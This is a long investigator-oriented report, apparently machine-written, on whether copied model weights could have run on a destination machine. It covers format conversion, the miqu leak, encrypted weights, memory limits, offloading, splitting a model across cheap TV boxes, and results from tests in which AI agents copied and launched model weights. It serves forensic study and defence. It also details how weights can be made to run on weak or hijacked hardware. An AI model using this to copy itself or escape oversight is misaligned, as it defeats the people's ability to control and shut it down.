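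If the unpacking software is missing, the engine can convert the weights to a wider type when it loads them. Widening MXFP4 to bfloat16 is normally exact because bfloat16 can store all the products, but it takes nearly four times the memory. Later in the same discussion, a user with a 40 GB A100 GPU got a message that the required packages were missing and that Transformers would widen the model to bfloat16. The GPU then ran out of memory. Gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion weights, which take up about 42 GB at two bytes each. According to the Transformers documentation, 16 GB is enough for the MXFP4 version.

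A user in the forum thread *GPT-oss-20b* ran out of memory on eight 40 GB A100 GPUs while converting the model's MXFP4 weights to a wider format for training. The user had told each process to load the model onto that process's own GPU, which may be why the combined 320 GB didn't help. The user could run the model on the same GPUs with the weights left in MXFP4, despite believing that A100s didn't support it. Converting an FP8 model to a 16-bit format only doubles its size, because FP8 already uses one byte per weight.

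Someone can also convert in the other direction to save memory. Nebius' *weights conversion* provides a script that converts gpt-oss from bfloat16 to MXFP4. It leaves sensitive parts such as the router and the embeddings at full precision, splits the result into several files, writes a new index, updates the configuration and copies the tokenizer. Unlike a change of container, this conversion normally loses some precision.

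New hardware can also cause problems. In *4 bugs causing ! output + gpt-oss-120B at 59 tok/s*, a user of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, traced output made up of exclamation marks to software bugs. The user eventually ran gpt-oss-120b on a DGX Spark at 59 tokens per second.

For an unsupported number type, the evidence to keep is each tensor's type, the GPU's model, compute capability and free memory, and the versions of the engine, driver and supporting packages. The full start-up log matters more than the final error. For example, if the line before an "out of memory" error shows that the library was converting the weights to a wider type, the unsupported type may have caused the error.

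### What users made of the miqu leak

In January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on the forum 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old model his company had trained from Meta's Llama 2. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized, watermarked version.

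Hugging Face's *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* recounts that the leak consisted of three GGUF files with roughly five, four and two bits per weight, without the 16-bit original. Anyone with llama.cpp and enough memory could run these files immediately, and Nexesenex, the user who posted the page, dates the first tests to 29 January. The files also contained the tokenizer and the settings, so nobody had to guess that miqu uses a position base of 1,000,000 instead of Llama 2's 10,000. With the wrong base, perplexity rose from 4.65 to 5.34 even on 512-token passages.

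The Transformers library could not read GGUF files at that time, and most fine-tuning tools needed 16-bit weights. alpindale published an early conversion, *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*, with a configuration file, a tokenizer and a single weight file of 48.8 GB. That is about 5.7 bits for each of the model's 69 billion weights, so the file can't have held them all at 16 bits. Another user, 152334H, widened the five-bit version to 16 bits and rearranged the tensors for PyTorch. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) dates this 16-bit version to 30 January.

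According to the model's page on Hugging Face, 152334H rotated the shapes "less wrongly" than alpindale. As a check, 152334H gave the same prompt to the new version and to the leaked five-bit file. The two answers matched for the first 22 words and then diverged. Small rounding differences between two engines can cause this, while a serious reshaping error would probably have shown from the first word. The new version clearly worked, since it scored 75.49 on MMLU and 67.70 on GSM8K's maths problems in Hugging Face's public ranking.

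Widening the leaked file could not bring back the precision that quantization had removed. The 16-bit version stores the same rounded values in more space. But it was good enough to build on:

- Nexesenex made smaller versions from the five-bit file. The new two-bit version had a perplexity of 3.68, better than the 3.86 of the leaked two-bit file, because Nexesenex first measured which weights mattered most on sample text and rounded those more carefully. The smallest version fitted on a 16 GB GPU, with a perplexity between 5.2 and 5.6.
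- Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* describes a model that somebody fine-tuned from the 16-bit version. It reportedly scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding.
- wolfram, in *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, published a larger model of 103 billion weights based on the 16-bit version.
- Hugging Face's *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ* offers the 16-bit version quantized again in GPTQ, a format for GPUs.

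The page for the 16-bit version eventually listed 25 fine-tuned models, 14 quantized ones and 50 merges with other models, although 152334H's licence forbids merging.

On 29 January, a copy of the five-bit file could not have run on a machine with only Transformers installed. Installing llama.cpp would have fixed that, and a version for Transformers was available a day later. The leaked files were never hard to run, and the missing 16-bit original turned out to matter little.

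A 16-bit copy may have been widened from a lower-precision file, so its weights are worth checking. If the file was widened from five bits, the values in each block of 32 weights fall on at most 32 evenly spaced levels in most tensors. Original weights don't have this pattern, so a copy that does came from a quantized release or leak, and the spacing may identify which one.

### Architectures the installed engine does not know

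If the installed engine has no code for a model's architecture, updating the engine is often enough to make the model run. Grok 2, for example, needs version 0.5.1 or later of the SGLang engine.

Sometimes the code needed to read a file exists before any official version includes it. *grok 2 GGUF* tells users to build llama.cpp from a proposed change, number 15539. The converted model relies on a tokenizer that a volunteer adapted. The standard llama.cpp of that time would have rejected the file, but a user who followed a few lines of instructions could run it. xAI had split its files eight ways, which required exactly eight GPUs. The conversion removed that split, so the machine needed only enough memory.

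An update can also break a model that used to work. danielhanchen, a developer at the AI company Unsloth, describes this happening to gpt-oss-20b with version 5 of the Transformers library. If the tensor names already matched, the library silently skipped a step in preparing the MXFP4 weights, so the model loaded but failed at its first computation. Converting the weights to a wider number format didn't help, because another change had left the experts' matrices the wrong way round.

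Whether a copy runs on today's software therefore doesn't establish whether it could have run last year. Investigators need the architecture's name from the configuration file, the exact engine version on the machine and its installation date. If the claim is that the copy couldn't have run by any means available there, they also need the date when working code first became public and evidence of whether the machine could download it.

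### Compiled engine files

Some operators compile a model for one kind of GPU to make it faster. NVIDIA's program for this, TensorRT, tries several ways to do each operation and saves the fastest ones as machine code, normally together with the weights. The result, called an engine or plan file, is much less portable than a checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* gives the default rules and the options that loosen them when somebody builds the file:

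| Property | Default | With a build option |
|---|---|---|
| TensorRT version | Exactly the version that built the file | Later versions too |
| GPU | Same compute capability | Any with capability 8.0 or higher |
| Operating system and processor type | Same as the machine that built the file | Windows, for a file built on Linux |

TensorRT stores its version and the GPU's compute capability in the engine file and won't load the file if either doesn't match. Smaller differences, such as the size of a memory cache or the number of processing units, cause only a warning. For example, an engine built on an RTX 4080 can run on an RTX 4090, usually with a small loss of speed.

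Two forum posts show errors caused by a mismatch between a file and the system loading it. In *Tensor rt confused about version*, iviti describes building an engine on a PC and moving it to a small computer for robots, which gave the error "expecting compute 7.2 got compute 7.5, please rebuild". In *Serialization assertion stdVersionRead == kSERIALIZATION_VERSION failed*, the installed software required format version 239, but the file had version 236.

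Someone who copied only the engine file can't follow the instruction to "please rebuild", because rebuilding requires the original checkpoint. TensorRT may have merged and rearranged the weights, so recovering a normal checkpoint from the file would take considerable work. Finding a matching machine is usually easier, since NVIDIA sells the same GPUs to thousands of customers, cloud companies rent them by the hour, and older versions of TensorRT are still available. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence that the model could not have run on the destination machine, but only weak evidence that it could not have run elsewhere.

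The error message is particularly useful because it often contains both version numbers. Investigators should save it and record the GPU's model, the TensorRT version and the operating system. They should also search the disk for a checkpoint from which somebody could build a new engine. They must be careful about reproducing the error, because NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source amounts to running an unknown program without a sandbox.

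### Recognising encrypted weights

Encrypting a whole safetensors file replaces the header length in its first eight bytes with ciphertext, which looks random. Eight random bytes have about a five in a trillion chance of giving a number below the library's limit of 100 million, so a loader almost always stops with HeaderTooLarge, the same error that a Git LFS pointer causes.

Other encrypted files open normally. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of safetensors that encrypts the tensors but leaves the header readable. Because the encrypted data has the same length and position as the original, an ordinary loader can open the file without an error and fill the model with ciphertext. Comparing tensor checksums would also be misleading, because the encrypted file would look like a fine-tuned version of the model, with the same tensor names, types and shapes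 but nearly all the data changed.

An examiner can recognize this format by four extra entries in the header: `__crypto_keys__`, `__encryption__`, `__policy__` and `__signature__`. They add only about 0.25 KB per tensor. If a format has no such labels, the examiner has to look at the stored numbers.

Most trained weights are small, so a few exponents occur again and again. In the three models that *ZipServ* (2026) examines in detail, the seven most common of the 256 possible bfloat16 exponents cover over 95% of the weights. In ciphertext, which looks random, any seven would cover about 2.7%. *LCT* (2026) finds a similar pattern in another model, Nemotron-H-8B, where 9 to 11 exponents cover at least 99% of the weights.

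Entropy expresses the same thing as one number. It is the average number of bits that an ideal compression program needs for each exponent:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of weights with a given exponent, and the sum covers all 256. Ciphertext gives 8 bits. *ZipServ* reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for real weights. The other eight bits of each weight hardly compress at all, so a 16-bit weight needs about 10.6 bits, or 66% of its size. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, got close to that in practice:

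| Data | Size after compression |
|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, bfloat16 | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B, FP8 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1, NVFP4 (four bits) | about 95% |
| Ciphertext | 100% |

The figure for ciphertext is what theory predicts. The test barely works for four-bit weights, which Heilper and Singer found almost uniformly random. Only the scales compressed well, to about 55%, so an examiner should test those separately. Ordinary compression programs compress less than these figures because they don't separate the exponents from the rest of each number. A compressed archive also looks random, but it normally starts with a recognisable marker, so the examiner should check for one before calling a file encrypted.

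Encryption may cover only part of a file. Zhu and colleagues let the owner choose which tensors to protect, and they suggest encrypting only the fine-tuned ones to save time. If the original model is public, somebody could replace the encrypted tensors with the corresponding ones from it, as with a lost shard.

### Keys and the moments when weights are readable

In *CryptoTensors*, each tensor has its own random key, which the file stores encrypted with a master key. Anyone who has both the file and the master key can read everything. The `__crypto_keys__` entry can give the master key's location, which may be a file on the same disk, a web address or a key server. Zhu and colleagues use 256-bit encryption, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try.

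Encryption with keys on an ordinary machine protects the weights only until that machine uses them. Zhu and colleagues' program decrypts each tensor on first use and then keeps the readable version in memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It uses an enclave, a protected part of the hardware whose memory even the operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how the key gets there:

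1. The enclave sends the key server a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running, along with a new public key.
2. The server checks the statement and encrypts the weights' key with that public key.
3. The enclave decrypts the key and then the weights, inside its protected memory.

The key server can run in three places. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change its access rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can run its own server, which avoids that risk but is hard to build securely. The server can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves the enclave.

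NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar design, in which the weights stay encrypted until the hardware and software pass the check and are then readable only in protected processor and GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the company operating the machines should not have the keys or the unencrypted weights. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service of this type. An intruder or an AI agent that copied the model files from such a machine's disk would get encrypted weights.

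The weights still have to be readable while the model runs. Programs can in principle calculate with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this too immature for AI models. Zhu and colleagues cite a model of only about 100 million weights that took several minutes for each pass this way. Some enclave designs also send unencrypted weights from the main processor to the GPU. Unless the developer trains the model inside an enclave, a readable version exists before encryption and may survive in storage or in a backup.

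Ordinary disk encryption is much weaker evidence than any of this. It protects a disk that somebody removes or a computer that is switched off. While the computer is running, programs with access to the files read them unencrypted, so a copy made that way isn't encrypted.

Encryption is the only format problem that can support the claim that a copy could not have run anywhere. Without the key, the copier could not have run the model even with a bigger machine or better software. The same files will work if the copier later obtains the key.

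The key server's log is the best evidence about the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, and for risky models they suggest keeping the server offline except when the weights need decrypting. According to NVIDIA, attestation usually happens once, when the workload starts. The number of key releases should therefore match the number of known starts, and any extra release needs an explanation. Investigators should also record changes to the server's access rules, the result of the randomness test, the list of encrypted tensors, any keys on the destination machine, and every place that held a readable copy of the weights.

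## Too little memory on the destination machine

A copy that is complete, readable and unencrypted can still fail to start because the machine has too little memory. This sign is harder to assess than it looks, because an investigator has to compare the memory the model needs with the memory the machine has, and both figures depend on how somebody runs the model. A shortage usually makes a copied model slow, and makes it impossible to run in only a few cases.

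### How much memory a model needs

An inference engine needs memory for the weights, for its cache of intermediate results, and for some overhead. The weights are the simplest part to calculate:

size of the weights in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit version needs a data-centre GPU or several gaming GPUs. The 4-bit version barely fits on a single gaming GPU with 16 GB if the text is short.

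Quantized files are larger than the formula suggests because they also store scales and keep some tensors at higher precision. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights raises 4 bits per weight to 4.5, so the 27-billion-weight model takes up 15.2 GB. The gap can be wider for small models. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 at 4 bits on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. The formula gives 0.5 GB, but the file was 768 MB, or about 6.1 bits per weight. Gemma has a very large vocabulary for a model of this size, so a high-precision input table probably explains much of the difference. An investigator who has the file should use its actual size.

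The cache grows with the length of the text. For every token, each layer stores the keys and values that its attention will need later:

cache per token in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. The last column of this table adds 35 GB for the weights at 4 bits and 2 GB for overhead:

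| Length of the text | Cache | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 1.3 GB | 38 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 10.7 GB | 48 GB |
| 131,072 tokens | 42.9 GB | 80 GB |

At the longest text length the model can handle, the cache takes up more memory than the weights. A machine with 48 GB of GPU memory would fail with the engine set to that length, but the operator could make it work well just by lowering that one setting to 4,096 tokens.

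The formula gives the cache size for one conversation, so ten at once need ten times as much cache. It overestimates the cache size for some newer models. DeepSeek V3, for example, stores its keys and values in a compressed form that takes only about 70 KB per token.

The overhead includes working space for the current computation, the engine itself and the GPU's driver. Two gigabytes is a reasonable allowance for a single user, but engines vary. The memory that a running engine occupies can greatly overstate what the model needs. By default, vLLM reserves about nine-tenths of the GPU's memory and uses the space not needed by the weights for its cache, so even a tiny model can appear to need 72 GB of an 80 GB GPU.

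### Making the model smaller

Quantization is usually the first thing to try. It would shrink the 27-billion-weight model from 54 GB to 27 GB at 8 bits, 13.5 GB at 4 bits and less than 7 GB at 2 bits, with a greater loss of accuracy at each step. Quantization made a version of the 70-billion-weight miqu small enough to fit on a 16 GB GPU.

A machine can quantize a model that is too large to fit in its memory. A conversion program can read one tensor, round it, write the result and go on to the next. The machine does need disk space, in this example 54 GB for the original and 13.5 GB for the 4-bit version. Someone short of disk space could convert one shard at a time and delete each original shard afterwards. A machine that holds a 16-bit copy and a conversion program may already have all it needs to make a version that fits in memory.

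Quantizing further saves less memory if the copy is already quantized. Somebody could perhaps halve the size of the four-bit gpt-oss, but not cut it to a quarter. Quantizing the cache helps with long texts. At one byte per number, the largest cache in the table would shrink from 42.9 GB to 21.5 GB.

### Keeping weights in ordinary memory or on disk

If the smallest acceptable version still doesn't fit on the GPU, the operator can offload part or all of it. The cost is speed. To produce a token, the engine has to read every weight that the token uses, so the speed of the storage sets a ceiling:

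highest speed in tokens per second = read speed / size of the weights read per token

For the 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits, with every weight used for every token, typical read speeds give these results:

| Location of the weights | Read speed | Highest speed | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 1,000 GB/s | 74 tokens/s | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary memory | 50 GB/s | 3.7 tokens/s | 2 minutes |
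| Solid-state disk | 3 GB/s | 0.22 tokens/s | 38 minutes |
| Hard disk | 0.15 GB/s | 0.011 tokens/s | 12.5 hours |

Moving only part of the model off the GPU slows it more than one might expect. Suppose a GPU holds 7 GB of these weights, just over half, and ordinary memory holds the other 6.5 GB. Reading the part on the GPU takes 7 milliseconds per token and reading the rest takes 130, so the speed falls from 74 tokens per second to about 7, which is still fast enough for a conversation.

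The ceiling is much higher for a mixture-of-experts model, because each token uses only some of the weights. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, gives a measured example from June 2026. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B has 26 billion weights and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. Findley ran it at 8 bits on an old storage server that cost less than $300 and had no GPU. The server's two processors also lacked newer instructions that speed up this kind of calculation. The model generated about 5.2 tokens per second and read prompts at about 16 tokens per second.

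The speed is plausible. Four billion weights at roughly 8.5 bits each come to 4.25 GB per token, so the server was reading about 22 GB per second, which is realistic for memory of that age. At the same read speed, a model that used all 26 billion weights for every token would have produced only about 0.8 tokens per second. The measurement comes from a small firm's own blog, but it is enough to show that the lack of a GPU is weak evidence that a copy could not have run.

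Offloading can happen without anyone choosing it. llama.cpp normally "maps" a weight file into memory, so the operating system reads each part from disk when the engine first uses it and discards parts when memory runs short. A model somewhat larger than the machine's memory may therefore start with an ordinary command. It will be slow, because the system keeps discarding weights that it soon has to read again. Swap space, an area of disk that the system uses as extra memory, can have a similar effect with other engines.

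### Fetching experts from disk

The Colibri engine takes this further by running GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, with the experts kept on disk and fetched when the router picks them. At 4 bits per weight the model needs 372 GB, which is consistent with the 370–400 GB download that contained the 16-byte shard. Many desktop computers have enough disk space to store the model, though few have enough memory to hold it.

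The published file sizes allow a rough estimate of Colibri's speed. One full Colibri file holds 426 weight tensors in about 2.69 GB, or 6.3 MB each. An expert normally has three matrices, or about 19 MB. If the router picks eight experts in each of 75 layers, a token needs 600 experts, or about 11.4 GB. A solid-state disk that reads 3 GB per second would take 3.8 seconds to read them, or 0.26 tokens per second. Reading the whole model for each token would take about two minutes.

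This speed is calculated, and the real one could be higher or lower. Neighbouring tokens often use some of the same experts, so an engine that keeps recently used experts in memory reads less from the disk. But many small reads can be slower than the disk's advertised speed, which is normally for one long read.

GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that reliably completed Zhou and Freeman's simplified replication test. During the test, it ran on a separate server because it was too large for the small machines it was spreading between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. But an ordinary desktop computer with a 1 TB disk could hold the 4-bit version and, with an engine of this type, probably run it at a fraction of a token per second.

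### Splitting a model across machines

Several machines that are each too small to hold a model can run it together. The simplest way is to give each machine a group of consecutive layers. The first machine computes its layers and sends the resulting list of numbers for the token to the second, which adds its layers' results to the list and sends it on. After the last layer, the final machine picks the next token and the process repeats.

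When a model is split by layers, the machines exchange very little data for each token. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each machine passes the next a list of 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at two bytes each, which a home network can send in a few milliseconds. The other common way to split a model is to cut each matrix into slices and give every machine a slice. The machines can then work at the same time, but they need much faster connections because they have to combine their results in every layer.

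Splitting a model by layers across several machines combines their memory but not their speed. A single conversation passes through the machines in sequence, so only one works at a time while the others wait. Running several conversations at once would keep more of the machines busy, but wouldn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

The machines don't have to be alike. The newsletter *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025) discusses Exo, a project that lets people build a home cluster from different types of hardware. Exo's developers combined NVIDIA's DGX Spark with an Apple Mac Studio and claimed four times faster inference. Since such software exists, an investigator can't dismiss a group of machines just because they come from different makers.

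### Anthropic's experiment with fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman, whose study Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, tried this with 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, small devices that connect a television to the internet. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. They connected the boxes over a local network and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, the same model that Findley used.

IT-Administrator's *Billighardware als KI-Brutstätte* reports that each of the 15 boxes held two of the model's 30 layers. The boxes had 60 GB of memory in total, or 4 GB each. At 16 bits, the model would have taken up 52 GB, or about 3.5 GB per box, leaving almost nothing for Android, the cache and the engine. At 8 bits it would have needed about 1.7 GB per box, and at 4 bits about 0.9 GB. This would explain why the model was compressed before it was divided, as Lautier reports in *Votre boîtier TV premier prix,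 futur nid à virus IA ?*.

The cluster produced 0.39 tokens per second, or one token every 2.6 seconds. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* puts this speed well under one word per second.

Lautier also says that none of the boxes could have run the model alone. That is right if the engine loads all the weights into memory, because even the 4-bit weights are more than three times the size of one box's memory. But a single box might be able to run the model if it has enough storage for the whole file and an engine that reads weights from storage as needed. Each token would then require reading about 2 GB of weights, which would take about 20 seconds from cheap flash storage at 0.1 GB per second. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take just under three hours.

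The experiment shows that 15 small machines can together hold and run a model far too large for the memory of any one of them. It is less informative about machines that an intruder or an AI agent has taken over.

Hijacked boxes are usually in different homes, so every exchange between them would cross the internet. According to Tom's Hardware, the measured speed benefits considerably from the short delays of a local network. The slowdown would depend on how far apart the boxes are. If each of the 15 exchanges per token took an extra 50 milliseconds, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6, and the speed would fall to about 0.30 tokens per second. With an extra 200 milliseconds per exchange, it would fall to 0.18, less than half the measured speed.

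All 15 boxes also have to stay on, because each holds layers that no other box has. If each box is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole model is available 86% of the time. At 95% each, this falls to 46%. Keeping a second copy of every layer would help a lot but take another 15 boxes.

The researchers had physical access to the machines and connected them deliberately. They separately tested whether a model could spread by itself, using simulated devices on which the agent installed a much smaller model that needed no splitting.

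Zhou and Freeman also estimated what Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them Android TV boxes, could run. At 15 machines per copy, two million machines could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with a combined capacity they estimated at roughly 40 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. IT-Administrator gives the total as about 80,000 tokens per second, or 0.60 per copy. At 0.39 tokens per second per copy, the total would be only 52,000. The larger figure may be based on several conversations running at once on each group of boxes.

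Tom's Hardware criticizes the comparison because two million infected devices would produce less output than a few blades (slim server modules) of older GPUs. It also notes that 4 GB of memory is a lot for such a cheap box. Both are fair objections to the idea of a powerful botnet, but an investigator with one suspicious group of boxes only needs to know whether that group could have run the model.

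### Whether a slow copy counts as a replica

This table shows the speed of each setup as the time a task would take. The rows are for the 15 boxes, the old server, and the DGX Spark whose owner fixed its software bugs. The last row is for a different model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | 500-token answer | Million-token task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 television boxes | 0.39 | 21 minutes | 30 days |
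| Server from 2013 without a GPU | 5.2 | 1.6 minutes | 2.2 days |
| DGX Spark | 59 | 8 seconds | 4.7 hours |

These times cover only writing, but an agent also has to read its instructions and the results of its commands, which can be much longer than what it writes. Findley's server read about three times as fast as it wrote. If the same ratio held for the boxes, they would need well over two hours to read a 10,000-token prompt before starting to answer.

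Pan and colleagues' definition of a replica has no minimum speed. A copy on 15 boxes could run separately and survive the loss of the original. Whether it has the same functionality depends on what the original did. A customer-service agent that takes 21 minutes to answer is useless in practice, but an agent that checks a website once a day and sends a short report can still do its job at that speed.

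A test for replicas can also unintentionally require a minimum speed. If a tester sends a greeting and gives up after 30 seconds, the boxes would have written at most 11 tokens, even if reading the greeting took no time, so the tester might record a failure. The agent's own program can cause the same problem. If it waits ten minutes for the model, it will abandon any answer longer than about 230 tokens. Raising the time limit would fix this, so investigators should check whether the failed requests in a log came from a broken model or one that was still writing.

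Some critics doubt that a slow copy matters. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports sceptics' arguments that models are too large to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study interesting but somewhat exaggerated, and said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis.

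Tom's Hardware gives the best numbers for this view. Zhou and Freeman estimate that Gemma would need 71–150 hours at the boxes' speed to set up an engine on a new device. Conventional malware can act within seconds. Tom's Hardware multiplies the fastest estimate for any model, 28 hours, by two million devices and gets about 6,300 years of work.

But that is the total work, which the copies would share. Going from one copy of Gemma to 133,000 takes 17 doublings. At 71–150 hours each, that would take 50 to 106 days if every attempt succeeds and nobody removes any copies. Both assumptions strongly favor the copies. Still, Zhou and Freeman expect this kind of replicator to double over days, and they think it would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off.

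A slow copy isn't an inert copy, then, and calling it one would be a mistake. It may be a poor replica or a useless one. The more helpful question is how much it could have written in the time it had:

greatest possible output = speed × time available

If a copy was on the 15 boxes for six hours before somebody disconnected them, it could have written at most about 8,400 tokens, or very roughly 6,000 words. That is too few for a long programming project but enough for a short command to send a file somewhere, which might take 50 tokens and about two minutes. In the same six hours, the 27-billion-weight model on a hard disk would write only 240 tokens.

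### Limits that are hard

A model can't run if its smallest working version is larger than the combined memory and disk of the machine and every other machine it can reach, because the engine needs access to all the weights.

GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion weights, which take up 372 GB at 4 bits each, 186 GB at 2 bits and 93 GB at 1 bit. A television box with 4 GB of memory and 64 GB of storage couldn't hold even the 1-bit version. Two such boxes might have room for it, but not for the 2-bit version. Removing half of the experts could make the 1-bit version fit on a single box, but the resulting model would very probably be useless.

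The storage limit rarely applies to a complete copy found on a disk, since the disk was evidently large enough for that version. It is more useful when investigators find only part of a copy, or a log of an attempted transfer to a device too small to hold all of it.

"The smallest version that works" also depends on the task. Saxton's small model ran and followed its three rules, but then switched on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices, so it may not be reliable enough to control a home's lights. Self-replication is much more demanding, and Tom's Hardware explains that the models capable of it are too large for cheap devices, while those that fit can't reliably complete the whole process. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) cites the study's conclusion that, for now, no model is both small enough and capable enough. Zhou and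 Freeman expect small models to reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, so an investigator should date any judgement about the smallest workable model.

A machine's main memory is rarely a hard limit by itself, because an engine can read one matrix, or part of one, at a time and needs to keep only the running list, the cache and its own code in memory. Some household devices have less than a megabyte of memory, which is far below the minimum, but a computer that can run a modern operating system usually has enough.

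Other apparent limits are settings or conventions. A container's memory limit caps how much a program may use, regardless of how much the machine has. An operator can raise that limit, but a program confined to the container normally can't. Some memory cards use an old file system, FAT32, that can't store a file of 4 GB or more, but splitting the weights into smaller shards solves that.

### What investigators should record

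Much of this evidence disappears when somebody restarts or rebuilds the machine, so investigators should collect it early:

- The GPU's model, its total memory and the amount that was free at the time. Another program may have been using most of it, and could have stopped at any moment.
- The total and free main memory, the swap space and the processor's type.
- The size, free space and measured read speed of every disk, including network drives. The read speed is what turns an offloaded model into an estimate in tokens per second.
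- The memory and disk limits of the container or virtual machine, and whether anything inside it had permission to change them. A server with 256 GB of memory is no help to a program that may use only 8 GB.
- The exact size of the weight files, the engine's settings for text length and offloading, and any quantization tools or half-converted files.
- The other machines that the destination could reach, with their memory, their free disk space and the delay between them. Steady small messages passing between machines in a fixed order may mean that they were sharing a model.
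- Every out-of-memory error, with its time and the lines before it. On Linux, the system's own log also records when it kills a program to free memory.

The significance of an out-of-memory error can depend on when it occurs. An error while the engine is loading the weights supports the claim that the copy could not run as found. If the weights load but the engine then fails to reserve its cache, a shorter text limit would probably have let the model start. An error after several minutes of normal operation, when a long conversation has filled the memory, is evidence that the copy did run.

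## How often copied models ran in replication tests

A copied model can fail because of a missing shard or an out-of-memory error, but it can also not respond when nothing is wrong with it. An investigator needs a rough idea of how common that is. Several research groups have told AI agents to copy a model to a second machine and start it there. In tests by Air and colleagues at Palisade, the weights reached the second machine 224 times, and 94 of those copies answered a request. For 92 of the other 130, the agent never launched an inference engine, so those runs did not test whether the copy worked.

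### The Palisade counts

Air and colleagues divided each run into eight milestones. The first four concern breaking into the target machine. In the other four, the agent finds the model's files, copies the weights, launches vLLM and gets an answer from the copy. The success rates they emphasise cover all eight milestones, so they are a poor guide to how often a model runs once its weights have been copied. For example, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of its first-stage runs, excluding refusals, but all nine runs in which it copied the weights ended with a working copy.

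The table below therefore starts with the runs that copied the weights. Air and colleagues give the counts for each model and stage, and the totals and percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Agent | Copied the weights | Launched vLLM | Copy answered | Share that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 83% |
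| GPT-5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 12 | 12 | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 16 | 16 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, three stages | 47 | 35 | 25 | 53% |
| Total | 224 | 132 | 94 | 42% |

A tenth model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, never found the files it was supposed to copy.

Some of these samples are very small. With the method Air and colleagues use for their error margins, four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 51%, and GPT-5's zero successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

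The overall figure of 42% is an average of very different results. The six Claude and GPT models all copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, but the share of their copies that answered ranged from 0% to 83%. Since the weights were the same, the difference must come mainly from how well each agent installed them.

Newer agents did much better. The four Claude and GPT models released in 2025 got an answer from 8 of their 82 copies (10%), while the two released in early 2026 got an answer from 41 of 64 (64%). An investigator who knows which model did the copying should use the figure for that model, or for a similar one, rather than the average. For an agent newer than any in the table, even 64% may be too low.

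### Why the silent copies were not shown to be incapable

Air and colleagues provided target machines with suitable GPUs and enough disk space for the weights. According to their published instructions for the Claude and GPT agents, the target also had internet access. When GPT-5 left a silent copy on such a machine, the copy may well have been unable to run as found, for example because vLLM was not installed. But Opus 4.6 got the same weights running on the same kind of target 29 times. If GPT-5's copy was complete, it could have run with the means available, and the third of the four claims about a failed copy would be false.

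For 38 copies, an agent launched vLLM but got no answer. A damaged file or a lack of memory would show up at this stage. Opus 4.5 accounts for 20 of these copies. It got six answers from 26 launches, whereas Opus 4.6 got 29 from 34 with the same weights, which again suggests that the installation was at fault. A launch also counts even if the model didn't finish loading. An engine that crashed because of a wrong setting would count as launched, and so might one that was still reading 119 GB of weights when the agent gave up.

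In runs that failed after the main agent had started a second agent to do the copying, the usual cause, according to Air and colleagues, was a transfer that timed out or a full context window, neither of which is a fault in the weights. A context window is full when the agent has used up the amount of text it can handle at once.

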